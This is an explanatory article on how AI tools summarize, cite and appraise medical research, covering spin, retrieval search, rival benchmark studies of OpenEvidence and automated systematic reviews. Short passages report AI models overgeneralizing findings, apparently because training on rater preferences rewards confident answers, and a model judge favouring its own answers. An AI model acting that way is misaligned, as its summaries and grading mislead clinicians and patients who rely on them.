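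Most models could detect spin to some extent when asked about it directly. They classified 67% of the abstracts correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But spin still shifted the benefit ratings of the models best at detecting it more than it shifted the clinicians' ratings. A model can therefore recognize spin and still not discount the claim unless prompted to.

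Yun and colleagues therefore tried three changes to the prompt:

- With a correct label stating whether the abstract contained spin, the average shift fell from 3.38 to 1.94 points.
- With the model's own earlier verdict as the label, it fell to 2.59.
- When one prompt asked the model to decide whether there was spin and then rate the benefit, it fell to 1.14, not far above the clinicians' 0.71.

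A clinician could do the last of these, since it needs no outside label. For GPT-4o Mini and the colposcopy trial, it brought the two ratings to 4 and 2. The prompt also told the models to be more skeptical of any abstract with spin, so part of the improvement may come from the models marking down whatever they flagged. A small shift doesn't prove good judgment, because a model that rated every treatment 2 would show no shift.

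The researchers repeated the work with 150 abstracts from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. The average shift was 1.99 points, smaller than with the cancer abstracts. The correct label cut it to 1.05, but the models' own labels made no difference (2.00). The combined prompt also helped less than before. The effect of spin seems to carry over to other fields more reliably than the remedy.

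Two features of the design weaken the contrast with clinicians. The clinicians' figures are imprecise and come from the earlier trial, and no clinician took part in the new study. The neutral abstracts also differ from the originals in content as well as wording. One adds death rates that the original left out and states outright that the treatment was not more effective. A reader who changes a rating by several points after such additions is not necessarily gullible, although the clinicians saw the same texts and changed their ratings less.

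Yun and colleagues also had the models rewrite each abstract in language a fifth-grader could understand. Three models then rated the treatments from these versions. They still rated treatments 2.47 to 4.32 points higher, depending on the model, when the original abstract contained spin than when it did not. Spin evidently survives simplification, but no patients or other people rated these texts, so their effect on human readers is unknown.

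### Why the verdicts differ

These results mostly don't contradict each other, because the researchers gave the models different material and counted different faults.

Take the input first. The physicians who scored ChatGPT-3.5 compared its summaries with abstracts, and so could not mark it down for anything the abstract left out. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model from OpenAI rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of their articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and the conclusions than in the discussion. A chatbot that can't get past a paywall may therefore start from the boldest version of a finding. The user can prevent this by uploading the full paper, which at least makes the limits available to the model. It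 does not ensure that they reach the summary. Compared with the source text, the odds of a broad conclusion were about 9 times as high when ChatGPT-4o summarized abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, and about 24 times as high when it summarized full articles. (The articles and prompts were different, so this is a rough comparison.)

The definition of an error matters at least as much. If a model writes, "The tablet reduces admissions in heart failure," a rater checking facts against the abstract might well pass the sentence. Peters and Chin-Yee would count it as a broad claim, and Yun and colleagues would ask how favorable an impression it leaves. A summary can easily score 12 out of 13 on a checklist and still be too broad and leave too favorable an impression.

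*Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that raters are another source of disagreement. Two people and three versions of ChatGPT (3.5, 4 and 5) each wrote short notes on the full text of the same 15 papers. Two epidemiologists then assessed all 75 notes, which were not labelled by writer. One found at least one error in 36% of the AI notes and 17% of the human ones, and the other found errors in 64% and 27%. Both found errors in a larger share of the AI notes, the opposite of Guthmann and colleagues' result, although chance could explain the first assessor's difference. The two studies' results may differ partly because this one pooled three versions of ChatGPT, two of them old.

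Hiding the source did not work well either. More than nine times out of ten, the stricter assessor correctly guessed whether a person or ChatGPT had written a note. If raters can recognize AI prose, their opinion of AI may affect their scores, in either direction. Using another model as the judge introduces other biases, and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists one toward text in a certain position and another toward the judge's own output. Peters and Chin-Yee's measure depends less on taste because it is based on tense and wording. An independent coder who did not know the source agreed well with their coding (kappa 0.79 to 0.95), much better than reviewers usually agree on risk of bias.

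None of the studies used a model released in 2026, so their error rates don't transfer directly to the models clinicians use now. The newest model to write summaries was ChatGPT-5, which Colder Carras and colleagues added in September 2025. One might expect current models to make fewer factual errors, but overgeneralization is harder to predict, because several of the newer models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study did worse than their predecessors. The researchers suggest this is because developers train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer confident, widely applicable answers. If so, better models won't necessarily write narrower summaries.

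The prompt is the one factor the user controls. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, evaluated a newsletter in which OpenAI models summarize trial abstracts for hospital doctors. They first asked the model only to summarize the abstract, then wrote a longer prompt in which they listed the facts to include and told the model to leave out anything the abstract didn't report. One reviewer checked the summaries of 96 trials and counted a fact as accurate only if the summary included it and stated it correctly.

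| Fact | Bare request | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% |
| Blinding | 59.7% | 92.2% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% |

Many of the failures under the bare request were probably omissions rather than false statements. Even with the detailed prompt, about one summary in seven lacked the right sample size, and 4 of the 96 contained information that wasn't in the abstract. In 30 later summaries from autumn 2025, the researchers found one wrong sample size, two wrong comparators and one wrong primary outcome. They found no errors about the patients or the treatment, but with only 30 summaries, the true rate of such errors could still be around 10%.

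This prompt worked where Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy backfired, probably because "state the comparison group" gives a model a specific task and "avoid inaccuracies" does not. Clinicians should therefore list the items a summary must contain and ask the model to write "not reported" for any item missing from the paper.

### A line-by-line check

The same list of items can serve for checking the result. Seven are enough for most trials of a treatment: population, comparison, primary outcome, absolute effect, harms, limits and added advice. Suppose a chatbot has produced this summary of the invented trial of the heart failure tablet:

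> The tablet reduces hospital admissions in patients with heart failure. In a randomized trial of 2,000 patients, it cut admissions by 20% compared with usual care, and by 40% in those under 65. It was well tolerated. Clinicians should consider adding it for patients at risk of admission.

An AI summary of a paper reads well, and most of its numbers are correct. A reader can check the summary against the full paper's eligibility criteria, flow diagram, and tables of results and adverse events.

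| Line | Wording in the summary | Facts in the full paper | Origin of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | "patients with heart failure" | Nobody over 75 or with severe kidney disease took part | Abstract |
| Comparison | "usual care" | Placebo | Model |
| Primary outcome | "reduces hospital admissions" | Admission for heart failure within a year; no significant difference (P about 0.12) | Both |
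| Absolute effect | "by 20%" | From 10% to 8%, or 2 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 4.5) | Abstract |
| Harms | "well tolerated" | Dizziness led 7% to stop the tablet and 3% to stop the placebo | Abstract |
| Limits | None | 80 patients with unknown outcomes; no plan to analyze patients under 65 separately | Abstract |
| Added advice | "Clinicians should consider adding it" | The investigators only call it "a promising option" | Model |

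The first line is enough to decide the question for the man of 78, because he could not have joined the trial. A clinician who checks only one line before treating a particular patient should usually check that one. The comparison affects how far to trust the result, because patients in a trial against usual care know whether they are getting the new drug.

The model dropped "heart failure" from "heart failure admissions" when it summarised the primary outcome, so the claim now also covers admissions for falls and pneumonia. It also wrote "reduces", although the trial was too small to show whether the tablet works. This second change was easy to make because the investigators gave the 20% figure in the abstract without a confidence interval or P value.

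Advice in a summary needs checking even when the clinician asked for it. Every LLM-DOCS summary includes an answer to "Should I adopt this intervention?" The answer may be sensible, but it depends on costs, alternatives and other trials, so a reader can't confirm it from the paper. It is best to treat such advice as the model's opinion and leave it out of any account of what the investigators found.

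The last column has a practical consequence. A reader who compares the summary with the abstract alone will catch the faults that the model added and miss those that it copied. The full paper is what exposes the age limit, the dizziness and the missing patients. A corrected version needs only about 20 more words:

> A one-year trial compared a tablet with placebo in 2,000 patients with heart failure. None were over 75 or had severe kidney disease. During the trial, 8% of patients on the tablet and 10% on placebo were admitted to hospital for heart failure (difference 2 percentage points, 95% interval −0.5 to 4.5). Dizziness led 7% to stop the tablet and 3% to stop the placebo. The investigators lost track of 60 patients on the tablet and 20 on placebo.

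### Accurate summaries of flawed studies

The corrected summary passes all seven lines, but its main figures may still be wrong about the tablet. The investigators calculated them by assuming that all 80 missing patients stayed out of hospital, and an accurate summary repeats any error this assumption caused.

Other flaws are even harder to detect from the paper. If staff had foreseen the assignments and steered healthier patients toward the tablet, the word "randomized" might still appear in the paper and in an accurate summary. Evidence of a switched primary outcome would be in the trial registry, which a model given only the paper doesn't have.

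High accuracy scores don't show that a paper's conclusions are sound, because researchers judged the summaries against the paper's own text. Zorcic and colleagues, for example, would have given a top score to a correct summary of a badly biased trial. Peters and Chin-Yee would have counted a sweeping conclusion as faithful if it appeared in the original paper. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) describes a related gap in the evaluation of AI-written research reports, where every document a claim cites can support it, yet the claim can still omit what those documents leave uncertain.

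A model can add a warning about a study's quality, and some do so more often than people. In the study by Colder Carras and colleagues, between 73% and 80% of ChatGPT's notes covered both the quality of the paper and its place in the wider literature, compared with 10% to 27% of the human notes. The assessors gave credit for these comments whether or not they were right, and some were wrong. For example, ChatGPT-4 attributed a variety of experimental methods to a narrative review, which involved no new experiments. A clinician has to check such comments against the methods section before relying on them, as with the rest of the summary.

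## Checking an AI answer drawn from many papers

A clinician who doubts a summary of one paper knows which paper to open. An AI answer tool also chooses which papers to summarize, so its answer can be wrong because it left out a relevant study. In 2026, two comparisons reached opposite conclusions about whether OpenEvidence answers physicians' questions better than general models such as ChatGPT do. Neither tested whether the papers cited in an answer supported it.

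### From question to cited answer

Most of these tools find and use papers by a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, Alex Knapp, a graduate student at the University of Chicago, argues that the search is the weak point. In its standard form, the process has five steps:

1. Software splits the papers into passages, and an encoding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
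2. When a clinician asks a question, the same model converts the question into a list of the same length.
3. The software scores each passage by its similarity to the question and keeps the top few.
4. A language model receives the question with these passages and writes the answer.
5. The model inserts references as it writes, or software matches them to the finished sentences.

Step 3 usually uses cosine similarity as the score, which is (q · p)/(|q| × |p|), where q and p are the lists of numbers for the question and the passage. To get q · p, multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the products. |q| is the square root of the sum of q's squared numbers, and |p| is calculated the same way. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

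A simplified search tool might describe each text with three numbers, for how much it concerns stents, angina and drug treatment, and rank texts by their cosine similarity to the question. The question "Should I stent this patient with stable angina?" might be (1, 1, 0). A cardiologist's report on 50 of his own stent patients is also (1, 1, 0), so it scores 1. A randomized trial of stents plus drugs against drugs alone is (1, 1, 1) and scores 2/(√2 × √3), or about 0.82. The weaker study ranks higher because it matches the question more closely. The formula does not account for randomization, sample size or date.

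In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn each question into a search of PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers. The model then discarded irrelevant abstracts, summarized the rest and combined the summaries. The researchers also instructed it to favor stronger study designs and to cite original research over narrative reviews.

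### How an answer about stents can go wrong

Knapp's example is stable angina, chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion. For years, the obvious treatment seemed to be opening the narrowed artery, usually with a stent, a small mesh tube that holds the artery open. In the COURAGE trial, published in 2007, adding this procedure to good drug treatment did not reduce deaths or heart attacks. The later ISCHEMIA trial strengthened the case against routine stenting, though stents can still relieve the pain. A clinician who asked about stents in 2008 needed to hear about COURAGE, a single new trial in a literature that mostly favored the old practice.

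The software may not have access to a relevant trial. Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* asks how anyone can be confident that answers represent the full evidence when the tool lacks access to every journal. Some tools, such as Lozano and colleagues' system, have only a trial's abstract, without the paper's methods section and tables.

Even a trial in the collection may be left out in step 3. Suppose 40 papers favor stents and two new trials do not, all 42 are equally similar to the question, and the software in effect picks ten at random. The chance that it leaves out both trials is (32 × 31)/(42 × 41), or 58%. If it picks 20, the chance is still 27%. Real searches don't pick at random, and the odds improve as other papers begin to discuss the new trials, but the first few years after a reversal are risky. Reversals are fairly common. Knapp cites a count by Prasad and Cifu in which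 about 13% of the articles making claims about medical practice in one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine* overturned an accepted practice.

Knapp proposes giving extra weight to recent papers and stronger study designs. The two need balancing, because a recency bonus that would have lifted COURAGE in 2008 could now lift a small new study above it. A reader of the essay asked OpenEvidence whether it had these problems and posted the reply. According to the reply, the tool already weighs study design, source and date, and points out disagreements. That may be true, but a language model can produce a plausible account of its own software without access to how that software works.

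If the search does return papers on both sides, the model has to write one answer from conflicting passages. Knapp cites experiments by Javadi and colleagues in which contradictory documents cut accuracy by up to 20%. The answer might read, "Stenting improves symptoms and outcomes in most patients with stable angina, although the benefit varies." A reader would not guess that a large randomized trial had found no reduction in deaths or heart attacks.

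A citation can also point to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. A model might write that stents prevent heart attacks in stable angina and cite COURAGE, which found that they did not. Software that matches references by similarity could easily miss this error, since the sentence and the paper are on the same topic. A clinician who opens the paper will catch it immediately.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

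On June 12, 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone. Within weeks, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, using a question set called Real-POCQi.

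| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Peer-reviewed article | Preprint |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Specialized tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Questions | 500 exam questions, 500 HealthBench items, 100 clinicians' queries to NYU's in-house GPT | 620 physicians' queries to OpenEvidence, 187 HealthBench questions |
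| Physician raters | 12, for the 100 queries | 149, matched to questions by specialty |
| Task for raters | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose the better of two answers |
| Better rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rules for scoring the replies. The exam questions came from MedQA, a public set based on medical licensing exams.

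For the 100 real queries, three of the NYU study's 12 physicians scored each answer without knowing which system had written it. On a four-point scale, the general models averaged 3.62 (Gemini), 3.54 (GPT) and 3.52 (Claude). Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, averaged 3.27, and the two clinical tools averaged 3.24 (OpenEvidence) and 3.17 (UpToDate Expert AI). All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, though the difference in average scores was modest, at 0.28 to 0.45 points. No system produced significantly more harmful or invented content than the others, but 100 questions are too few to compare rare errors.

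The physicians' ratings were a late addition. In the first version of the paper, a single OpenAI model graded the HealthBench answers, so OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and one of the top-scoring systems. One peer reviewer called this circular and doubted that revision could fix the study. The reviewer also objected that the models might have seen the public questions in training, and that the researchers had typed questions into a browser for the clinical tools but sent them to the general models through an API, a direct connection for software. Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the 100 private queries and replacing the single grader with a panel of three models from different companies. The reviewer accepted this as an improvement but wanted the physicians' ratings to be the primary evidence, and noted that the study still did not compare citation quality.

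*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. The company alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest", saying it had refused the researchers' request for an API to build a competing product. Oermann replied that the researchers stood by the results and had disclosed their relevant interests. The company also complained that the models had probably trained on the test questions, which is a fair objection to the exam and HealthBench items but doesn't apply to the 100 private queries. UpToDate objected that nobody can reproduce results from a limited sample of questions. The researchers had released their scoring rules and some sample questions, but not the full set.

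Feng and colleagues published all their questions, answers and ratings. Their main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points (95% interval 18.4 to 30.8), Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Many comparisons ended in a tie. Against GPT-5.5, OpenEvidence won 45.0% on accuracy and lost 14.7%, and raters saw no difference in the other 40% or so. Its lead was smaller among physicians without an OpenEvidence account and on HealthBench questions (+14.1 for accuracy).

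GPT-5.5 may have done poorly partly because its answers were short. Its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system did better than its rivals on accuracy when its answer was longer. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, because their answers were about as long.

OpenEvidence supplied the queries for this study, ran the survey and paid the physicians, though none of the researchers works for the company. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance and hid the systems' names from the statistician. Patel and his co-author Anupam Jena also led the *JAMA* study of the company's query logs. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians between June 16 and June 21, and 149 of them (1.2%) completed the evaluation. This low response rate may be a bigger worry than the company's involvement, because physicians with strong views about AI may have been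 more willing to take part.

### Why the results differ

Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro. The NYU physicians ranked it first, but Feng and colleagues' raters preferred OpenEvidence.

Differences in the questions are a more likely cause. General models did better in the NYU team's study, which took its real queries from an in-house version of GPT, while OpenEvidence did better in the study by Feng and colleagues, which took its real queries from OpenEvidence. Clinicians may send different kinds of questions to each tool, and a company tunes its product to the questions it receives. But OpenEvidence also did better on the HealthBench questions, which did not come from its users, so there must be other causes too.

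One possible explanation is presentation, since the NYU physicians gave OpenEvidence only 2.84 for clarity. If its overall 3.24 is a plain average of the four scores, it averaged about 3.37 on correctness, completeness and safety, which is closer to the general models' overall marks. Feng and colleagues used an API for OpenEvidence partly to avoid the formatting faults that can arise when someone copies answers from a browser. The two teams also asked for different judgments, and a physician who scores answers one at a time may weigh their faults differently from one who sees two side by side. Nobody has run both methods on the same set of answers.

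Neither study settles which product a clinician should use. One of the NYU paper's peer reviewers cited a third result, in which a specialized model very narrowly beat the best general one on a benchmark called NOHARM. The leading systems are probably close enough that the choice of questions and the presentation of answers can change their ranking.

Replacing the physicians with AI graders would make such tests cheaper but less trustworthy. Feng and colleagues had three models judge the same pairs of answers. The models mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers especially highly, and its rankings had a correlation of −0.20 with the physicians'. A panel of all three models did little better, at −0.07. These figures are rough because there were only four systems to rank. The results weaken the NYU study's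 HealthBench scores, which came from a panel of the same models or earlier versions of them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studies self-preference in eight models using the 620 Real-POCQi questions.

### What raters' preferences say about truth

A blinded specialist's opinion is useful. A cardiologist will notice an answer that recommends a drug no cardiologist would use, or one that leaves out kidney function. When 12 physicians independently rank the same systems highest, they are probably responding to a real difference between the systems.

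But a rater can prefer one answer to another even when both are wrong. Raters also have little chance to check the answers. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and compare them on five points, which is too little time to open many sources. By contrast, the headache specialists in Lozano and colleagues' study spent over 120 hours on 200 summaries, or about 36 minutes on each.

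The problem is clearest in the ratings for source quality, where OpenEvidence had its widest margin in the main analysis (+38.8 points), even though these raters had not seen the citations, only the text of the answers. They may have relied on guidelines and journals named in the text, or on a general impression of authority. Results were similar among raters who did see citations, but seeing a reference to a good journal isn't the same as reading the paper. Raters who compared the same pair of answers also agreed only modestly, with kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five criteria and 0.09 on which answer was easier to verify.

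Fluency can also influence ratings. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who was not involved in either study, told Spichak that general models would have an advantage in the NYU ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. Raters also share the errors of their profession. In early 2007, a panel of cardiologists might well have preferred the answer that recommended a stent, and raters who had not yet heard of COURAGE could not have marked an answer down for omitting it.

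The same caution applies to a tool's popularity. In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) reported that physicians in a NOHARM experiment, when free to use any resource, used its tool in 22.3% of their responses and all other external AI chatbots in 19.8%. The company says a tool earns daily use "one accurate answer at a time". Physicians tend to stop using a tool that keeps failing them, but only if they notice the failures.

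### Real references and unsupported claims

A more direct test is to check the references, which early chatbots often invented. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence returned for 150 standard prompts. It confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals.

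The audit did not test whether the references supported the claims. Clinicians rarely check this themselves because it takes too long. The 150 answers in the audit contained 4,979 references, or about 33 per answer. At two minutes per reference, checking one answer would take over an hour.

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found 11 evaluations of the tool published by January 2026. They also reported no fabricated citations, but some found that the tool had misinterpreted papers it cited accurately. The tool performed best on structured questions that a guideline covers and less consistently on complex cases. It also tended to reinforce clinicians' decisions rather than change them. When a decision is wrong, an answer that reinforces it makes the clinician more confident without helping to correct the mistake.

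Lozano and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own system. Ten headache specialists each wrote a short review of one question, and others compared it with three AI versions without knowing who had written which. For correctness, the specialists' reviews scored 9.14 out of 10, Claude Sonnet's 9.12 and GPT-4o's 8.16. Raters deducted no points from Sonnet for fabricated citations, but the specialists lost the fewest points for misreading the literature and for leaving out key references. The specialists' reviews were also the first choice in 26 of 50 evaluations. Four comments mentioned mistakes typical of AI, such as wrongly labelling a text a systematic review. These models are now old, and newer ones may misread the literature less.

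Researchers have begun to test whether sources support each claim in an AI answer. For *MedCite* (2025), doctors checked whether the sources cited for statements in medical answers supported them. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) requires a model to supply a word-for-word quotation with each citation. Software can then check whether every claim has a citation and whether each quotation appears in its source, with no need for judgment. Another model decides whether the quotation alone fully supports the claim, and the researchers compared its verdicts with people's.

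Clinicians can use part of this method by asking the AI for the exact sentence behind a claim and searching the paper for it. If the sentence isn't there, the claim needs another source. If it is, the reader still has to check the surrounding text. For example, the abstract of the invented heart failure trial says that the tablet reduced admissions by 40% in patients under 65. That quotation would pass a word-for-word check, even though the investigators never planned the comparison.

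Errors of this kind have already turned up in practice. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues asked OpenEvidence specific drug questions. The tool made mistakes in dosing a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing miscarriage, it summarized research that did not apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice for Wisconsin health librarians, adds that most earlier research had overlooked errors in how the tool summarizes its sources. A few chosen questions can show that such errors happen, but not how often.

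The dosing error is worrying because a dose seems like the easiest thing to look up. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical education center, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for "a simple evidence lookup, like a drug dose" and a general model for difficult cases. But a wrong dose can look exactly like a right one, and a general model may not be safer. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) describes a test by Doximity in which general models made many dosing errors. Doximity sells clinical AI, and its own dose checker performed best. A study in *BMJ Open* found problems in half of the answers that five popular chatbots gave to clear evidence-based questions, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

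### A source check on a miscarriage answer

The miscarriage error makes a good exercise because an answer can contain it even when every link works. The case below, including the answer and its references, is invented, but the error is the one the Wisconsin researchers found.

A patient has a missed miscarriage at nine weeks, meaning that the pregnancy has ended but her body has not begun to pass the tissue. Misoprostol, a drug that makes the womb contract, can complete the process. Her clinician wants to know whether to give another drug, mifepristone, beforehand. The tool answers:

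> Misoprostol alone is highly effective for miscarriage, with complete expulsion in 95% of patients [4]. Pretreatment with mifepristone is therefore unnecessary [7].

1. Pick the claim that would change the treatment. Here it is the second sentence. The first matters because the second rests on it, and the clinician can skip any background on how common miscarriage is.

2. Write down the question before opening anything, in the four parts used for appraising a trial. The patient has a missed miscarriage at nine weeks, the intervention is mifepristone followed by misoprostol, the comparison is misoprostol alone, and the outcome is complete expulsion without surgery. Doing this first makes it harder to accept a paper on a nearby subject.

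3. Open the cited paper and see what kind of document it is. Reference 7 is a narrative review, and its sentence on mifepristone cites the trial in reference 4. The two references therefore amount to one study. The clinician also checks the date and looks for a correction or retraction.

4. Find the passage and compare it with the four parts. The trial's eligibility criteria specify incomplete miscarriage, in which the body has already passed some of the tissue. The investigators compared misoprostol with surgery, and nobody took mifepristone. The 95% is correct, but for different patients and a different comparison.

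5. Decide how far the paper supports each claim. The first sentence is partly supported, because it holds for incomplete miscarriage. The second is unsupported. A trial without mifepristone can't show that mifepristone is unnecessary.

6. Search outside the tool for whatever it missed. A current guideline on early pregnancy loss is the quickest place to start, followed by a PubMed search for randomized trials using the terms from step 2. Real trials have compared these two regimens, and found that giving mifepristone first makes complete expulsion more likely. The answer was therefore wrong as well as badly sourced, which steps 1 to 5 alone could not have shown.

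The last step is the easiest to skip when the citations look good. Knapp suggests two warning signs that take seconds to spot: a reference list with nothing from the last two years, and a confident answer on a subject the clinician knows to be disputed. A reader of the essay recommends asking the tool which recent studies contradict its conclusion. This may bring up a missing trial, but a reassuring reply is weak evidence that nothing is missing, because it comes from the same search of the same papers.

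To check a dose, such as that of the heart medication, the clinician should use the drug's official label or the hospital's drug reference. The cited paper is often the wrong source, because investigators may have tested a dose that regulators never approved or used it for another disease. The clinician should compare the reason for treatment, the route, the units, the interval between doses, the daily maximum and any reduction for poor kidney function. If the dose depends on body weight, the clinician should also redo the multiplication. At 0.5 mg per kg, a 70 kg patient needs 35 mg, but an AI answer could cite the right paper and still give 350 mg.

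## Letting AI rate the quality of studies

A source check shows whether a paper supports a statement, but not how far to trust the paper. Software could in principle judge that too. Developers have tried to automate every stage of a systematic review: screening studies, extracting their data, rating risk of bias, grading certainty and drafting conclusions. Screening has been tested often, with mostly encouraging results. Tests of risk-of-bias ratings have produced conflicting results, and hardly anyone has published a test of automated certainty ratings.

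### Screening studies

Reviewers start with thousands of search results, discard most of them on the title and abstract, and read the rest in full. Sensitivity (or recall) is the share of eligible studies that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of ineligible ones that it discards. Low sensitivity can change the result of the review, which is worse than the time wasted by low specificity. If a screener lost the two disappointing trials of the heart failure tablet, the pooled benefit would rise from 3 percentage points back to about 4, and readers would probably never know that the trials were missing.

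The best-known figures are for otto-SR, a workflow that Christian Cao and colleagues (2025) described in the preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. Cao and colleagues tested it on 32,357 citations from five reviews, taking the original reviewers' final decisions as correct. In the revised abstract, they report a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9% for otto-SR, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level human researchers.

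That human sensitivity is surprisingly low. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial of how much one person overlooks. If two people each missed 13% independently and kept every study that either one selected, they would lose only 1.7% (0.13 × 0.13). Real pairs do worse, because both people tend to miss the same unclear abstracts. Still, Elicit, which sells review software, puts the sensitivity of human pairs at 98%. If that is right, otto-SR would be about as sensitive as a pair of human reviewers, and much faster.

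Other models vary more. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* compared three of them with human reviewers on five reviews. When screening titles and abstracts, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review and spared people 62% to 97% of the reading. Qwen 2.5 saved even more work but lost between 11% and 23% of the eligible studies. Even 90% can be too low, because a review with 20 eligible studies would lose two. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues tested six models on 23 Cochrane reviews. Performance differed between reviews, so a model that does well on heart drugs may do worse on physiotherapy.

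Most search results are obviously irrelevant, so high specificity is easy to achieve. The MetaSyn benchmark is harder because it includes papers that look relevant but don't meet the eligibility criteria. *The 52.7% Problem* (2026), a blog post, reports that the benchmark pairs 442 expert reviews from Nature Portfolio journals with about 140,000 PubMed articles. Searches could find up to 90.9% of the right studies, but the post calls AI agents "alarmingly unreliable" at selecting them.

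### Extracting data

Reviewers next copy the numbers from each paper into a table. One mistake can reverse a finding. If someone swaps the 80 and the 100 hospital admissions in the invented trial, the tablet appears to increase admissions.

Cao and colleagues tested this step on 4,495 data points from 495 studies. For the reference standard, adjudicators reexamined the original reviewers' entries without knowing their source. Otto-SR got 93.1% right and the human researchers 79.7%. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* (Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues, 2025) reported a lower accuracy of 75.3% for o3 on a set of later studies. On another set, GPT-4o reached 84.4%, and 96.3% after the researchers adjusted their method. They concluded that their system could help a human reviewer with text items but could not yet replace people for numbers.

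A model's measured accuracy also depends on who checks its output. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, two people checked the outcome data that three models extracted. They agreed on whether an entry was an error only 76% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. A gap of a few points between two products may therefore come from differences in how the checkers judged errors.

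Some errors are also more serious than others. At 93.1% accuracy, a table of 100 entries contains about seven mistakes. Seven misspelled funder names would do no harm, but a single wrong event count could.

### Twelve Cochrane reviews in two days

Cao and colleagues then combined the steps and had otto-SR redo and update the main analysis of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 citations. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may be newer than those reviews, since otto-SR was also updating them. After two people checked the outputs, the result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

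A P value can cross 0.05 after a small shift in the estimate, so a change in significance doesn't always call for a change in treatment. Three changes in 12 would otherwise be a strong argument for updating reviews more often.

In a conference abstract from May 2026, Cao claims "superhuman performance" and the equivalent of about 12 years' work in two days. But in the revised preprint, the team claims only "high performance" and makes the human checking explicit. The two days presumably don't include that checking.

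Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the test, and UBC Wiki notes that the developers have not released the software publicly. Two groups with rival systems have criticized the evaluation. *meta-pipe* (2026) points out that it used a language model as judge and reported no costs. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) also criticizes the use of a model as judge and adds that the evaluation did not score each stage separately. The revised abstract partly answers these two objections by describing human adjudication and reporting separate results for screening and extraction. A wider survey, *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), found that studies in this field rarely have safeguards that a reader can verify.

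Cochrane is now running its own test. It chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from a shortlist of nine tools that included otto-SR. Cochrane based the choice on information from the developers, not on real-world use, so otto-SR's rejection is weak evidence about its accuracy. *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, a comment on Cochrane's experience, raises the separate concern that private companies developed most of the available tools, when reviews of drugs and devices need to be independent of industry.

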